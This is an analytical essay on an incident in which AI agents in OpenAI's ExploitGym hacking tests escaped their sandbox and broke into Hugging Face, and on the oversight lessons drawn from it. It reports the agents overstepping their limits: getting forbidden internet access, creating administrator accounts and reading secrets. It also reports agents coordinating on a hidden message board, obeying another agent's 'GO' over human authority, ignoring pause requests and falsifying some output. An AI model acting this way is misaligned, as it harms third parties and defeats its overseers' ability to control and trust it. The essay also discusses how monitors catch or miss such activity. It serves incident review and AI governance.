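Some of the signals OpenAI needed didn't exist. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), automated monitors read the reasoning of models in many training runs and of most internal coding agents, but didn't cover these tests. Even a small manual check might have found the message board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. If the number was 50,000, the 1,200 that used the board were 2.4% of them, and a random sample of 100 runs would have had a 91% chance of including at least one. A reviewer would still have had to find the right part of an extremely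 long record.

Other signals existed but didn't reach the people who could act on them. The internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. Yet when the software store failed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They handled the failure as a break-in to one service. Responders blocked the known routes and rebuilt the store, which also cleared the board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the afternoon of the 8th the agents had internet access and a new board.

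The people who received the alert of 27 June traced the network scan to ExploitGym and discovered the message board, but advised against stopping. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. A hacking test produces suspicious activity even when it goes well, so they may have thought the agents were simply doing the test. In situation-awareness terms, they perceived the activity and understood much of it, but didn't foresee where it would lead. OpenAI writes that they "advised", so it's also unclear who would have decided to stop.

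Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion, because agents launched later carried it out. Telling the leaders about the message board might have helped more, since they would then have known about it when the tests were due to resume.

OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ slightly on how serious the missed warnings were. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", a line also quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the blog post, it uses "should" instead of "could".

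Even the public disclosure didn't immediately reveal the connection. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI found out its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If they had found it by 17 July, when OpenAI first got in touch, the two companies could have made the connection three days earlier by sharing their findings.

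### Was it too fast to stop?

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from the 107.8 hours between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to a passage that Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes. The average pace was:

*17,600 actions / 107.8 hours = about 163 actions an hour*

This is 2.7 actions a minute, only slightly more than the 2.5 of a single agent in the everyday coding logs discussed earlier. At that pace, a 30-minute delay allows about 82 more actions. A person who knew where to look could read them in about seven minutes, at five seconds each.

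Daily totals of actions varied widely around the average. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives them as 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. On 11 July, the busiest day, the pace averaged 320 actions an hour, so a 30-minute delay allowed 160 actions, compared with 24 the day before. Bursts within a day could have been much faster.

The count is also incomplete, because it covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover from the logs of one sandbox the agents used. It doesn't include the messages, which averaged more than 500 an hour. Reading all 70,000 messages at five seconds each would take 97 hours. Wijk and colleagues used free AI usage worth about $400,000 to help analyse the records, and still had to rely on AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

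WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, blames people for failing to control the agents and rejects the idea that the attack happened too fast for anyone to stop it. The dates largely support this, since OpenAI had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in. But after missing the earlier warnings, OpenAI would have had to respond very quickly to stop the intrusion itself. On 11 July the agents obtained Hugging Face's credentials at 04:38 and had posted them on the message board by 05:04. Once they could run commands on one of its servers, they gained administrator access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

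### Ten days to find every copy

On 19 July, the shutdown did not begin until five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, though the company doesn't say where its on-call staff were.

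In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, staff had reported that the whole family of internal research models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the files that contain the models. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it.

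On 29 July staff found another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, and shut it down too. It had little traffic, so a search for busy agents would have missed it. OpenAI reports no harm from it, but for six days, staff who trusted the 23 July report would have been wrong about what could still be run.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new rules make stopping the default when staff are unsure. Its monitors now alert security and research staff, with a goal of notifying them within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. At any hour, the most severe alerts page people who can end the run. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the activity. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule would have required them to show that continuing was safe.

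If the system had classed the alert on 19 July as severe, the rule would have required a pause well before 14:43, when the agents read the secrets. The pause would have been due by 12:33 if the page had gone out with the alert at 12:03, or by 13:03 if the notification had taken the full 30 minutes. But the alert might not have been classed as severe, because it came from a cybersecurity tool that had detected unusual account activity, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule mainly in connection with the monitors that read models' reasoning.

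The rule would have been too slow for part of the break-in. The credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after the agents obtained them, so even with a page at 04:38, the pause could have come four minutes too late. That pause could still have prevented what followed, because the agents didn't run their first command on a Hugging Face server until 16:07. If notification and the decision each take the full half-hour, the agents have an hour before the pause begins, enough time for 320 actions at their average pace on 11 July.

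A deadline can also encourage people to dismiss an alert so that an expensive run can continue. The technical report requires them to determine "conclusively" that the alert is false, but this safeguard depends heavily on who decides, because a researcher who has waited a week for results has a reason to see a false alarm. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, and says its new protocol will settle who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. In its two published accounts, OpenAI doesn't name the roles that hold these powers or explain what happens if the teams disagree. It would be safer to let any one team pause a run and require all three to agree before restarting it.

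OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. It eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Tests are a good place to begin, because stopping one by mistake usually wastes only time and computing power.

The rules for restarting may matter just as much. In July the tests resumed two days after responders discovered that agents had taken over the software store. After the second incident, OpenAI kept ExploitGym disabled and began reviewing other work case by case. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the intrusion, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

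A fair test of the rules would be an incident that the people who wrote them hadn't studied. The incident's records would have to show when the monitor raised the alert, how long staff took to pause the activity, and whether anything kept running afterwards.

### Would the monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the message board had been active since the evening of 8 July and agents often described openly in their reasoning what they were doing and why it was wrong. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours. Even a monitor with a 5% chance of noticing each agent would have had a 92% chance of noticing at least one of 50, if its errors were independent.

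But OpenAI tested the monitor after investigating this incident and improving the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, so success on the same records is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of incident. OpenAI also doesn't say how often the system would have paged staff about harmless runs that week.

The records may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some output in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. The cases they found were small trials, and their automated search missed others. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use different records from the ones Wijk and colleagues received. Their remit excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards work, so they didn't check the claim about earlier detection.

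Earlier detection also wouldn't have guaranteed an earlier stop. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the run continued. The claim therefore depends on the 30-minute rule as well as the monitor.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal duties on these questions, in Articles 14 and 26. They cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Article 14 applies to the provider, which develops the system or has it developed. The provider has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

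- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

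These duties were postponed and now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's tests even if they had already applied, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and a hacking test isn't among its high-risk uses. They normally wouldn't cover the developer's three coding agents either. Separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models include a duty to report serious incidents.

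The requirement for authority is most relevant to the July events, because a deployer can't satisfy the law by assigning someone who may only watch. But the Act doesn't say that this person must be able to act alone, or when someone must be available.

Article 14 also sets no time limit for a stop. It requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could argue that a faster system needs a faster stop. A provider could reply that its stop button works immediately. Both could be right if the button stops the system within a second but the overseer takes five hours to press it.

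The Act is even less clear about several agents working together. Suppose an employer uses one agent to rank job applicants and a separately bought agent to send emails. The ranking agent makes a mistake, and the overseer stops it while 200 rejection emails are waiting to go out. The ranking agent is high-risk and needs a stop procedure, but an agent that only sends emails probably isn't high-risk. The Act has no explicit rule on whether stopping the first agent must also hold the emails. The phrase "a safe state" could be read to require this, but only if the two agents count as one system or the provider has to plan for the connection between them.

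### A kill switch by government order

A bill in the US Congress would let a government official order AI systems to be stopped. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face intrusion. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, large developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it.

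Such an order would not have helped during the intrusion, because nobody knew whose agents were responsible until 20 July. OpenAI then shut the models down without an order, but did not find the last checkpoint until 29 July. A legal duty to be able to shut models down could lead companies to keep better records of where those models run. The bill's reporting duty would be narrower, covering only certain severe events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only outside structured testing. Since the intrusion began in a structured test, OpenAI might not have had to report it.

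### Who decides, and who stands in

An organisation can settle most questions of authority in advance by naming who may stop each system, who takes over if that person doesn't answer, and who may approve a restart. A second on-call person may not be enough, because both people may be away from their phones on a holiday. OpenAI's software store failed late on 4 July, a US public holiday. An automatic stop is the best backup when neither person can be reached.

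Staff also need to know that they won't have to justify every pause that turns out to be unnecessary. They will probably wait for more evidence if a false alarm means an argument with the research team, while everyone shares responsibility for a missed incident. Recording the reason for each decision, including decisions to continue, helps the next team on duty. A June note such as "agents on separate tasks are exchanging messages, run allowed to continue" would have helped the leaders in July.

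The record should keep later corrections separate from what people knew at the time. The companies' public statements changed as they learned more, and Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a dated correction preserves what the organisations knew, what changed and why.

Agents also need a reliable way to recognise authority. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it doubted whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent continued, writing in its reasoning, "GO authorization arrived!" In another case, agents ignored requests to pause. Permission to proceed should therefore come through a channel that other agents can't write to, and no system should depend on agents obeying each other's orders to stop.

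### An inventory of agents

The late discovery on 29 July suggests that an organisation needs a list of its agents and models before an emergency. The table shows some useful entries for the test agent in the developer's team, and the question each would have answered at OpenAI.

| Entry | For the test agent | Question in July |
|---|---|---|
| Person responsible | The developer, with a named colleague at weekends | Whom to wake on Sunday morning |
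| Running parts | The agent and one helper | Which programs the agents had started |
| Model and saved versions | One commercial model | Whether any checkpoint remained after 23 July |
| Access | The shared orders database | Which accounts and keys to cancel |
| Way to stop it | Withdraw database access, then end the program | How to halt every ExploitGym run at once |
| Outside services | The payment company | Which other companies to warn |

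Nobody can keep such a list by hand for tens of thousands of agents, so the software that launches agents should create each entry and refuse to start an agent without one. OpenAI is building tools to find and stop tests by workload, type of agent or task. These tools need much the same information.

Even an automatic list misses whatever agents create for themselves, such as the 22 administrator accounts. The organisation therefore has to compare the list with other evidence, including records of computing use, active accounts and network connections. It should investigate anything missing from the list. The checkpoint with little traffic would have been hard to find from network records, but a search of stored model files might have revealed it.

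### Drills

A drill can show whether the people, rules and tools work together. A team could plant a harmless but suspicious action in a test run without warning the on-call staff, then record when the monitor flags it, when someone answers the page, when that person decides whether to pause, and when the last agent stops. OpenAI plans continuous simulated attacks on its technical barriers, but in neither of its accounts does it mention rehearsing the decision to pause, the step that failed in June.

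The drills should include the conditions that caused trouble in July. One could take place early on a Sunday, with the first on-call person out of reach. Another could test whether responders find an agent missing from the inventory before they declare the shutdown complete. Some alerts should be false, so that the team can measure how often it stops legitimate work. A few successful drills, like a few successes in an agent's trial period, are only weak evidence of reliability.

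Hugging Face's experience suggests rehearsing the investigation too. It tried to analyse the attackers' logs with commercial AI models, but they refused to process real attack commands. It then ran an openly available model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. It now advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident.

### Contacts at affected parties

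An agent that goes wrong may affect organisations that its owner has never worked with. OpenAI's investigation involved Hugging Face, the maker of the software store, a cloud company whose customer the agents had attacked, and another service where they had stored files. A contact list prepared in advance would probably have omitted at least one of them, so staff also need a quick way to find another company's security team and permission to contact it before they are certain what happened.

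The first message should contain details that the other side can check, such as times, account names and server addresses. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked about its own data. Three days later it asked about particular credentials, and Hugging Face recognised them.
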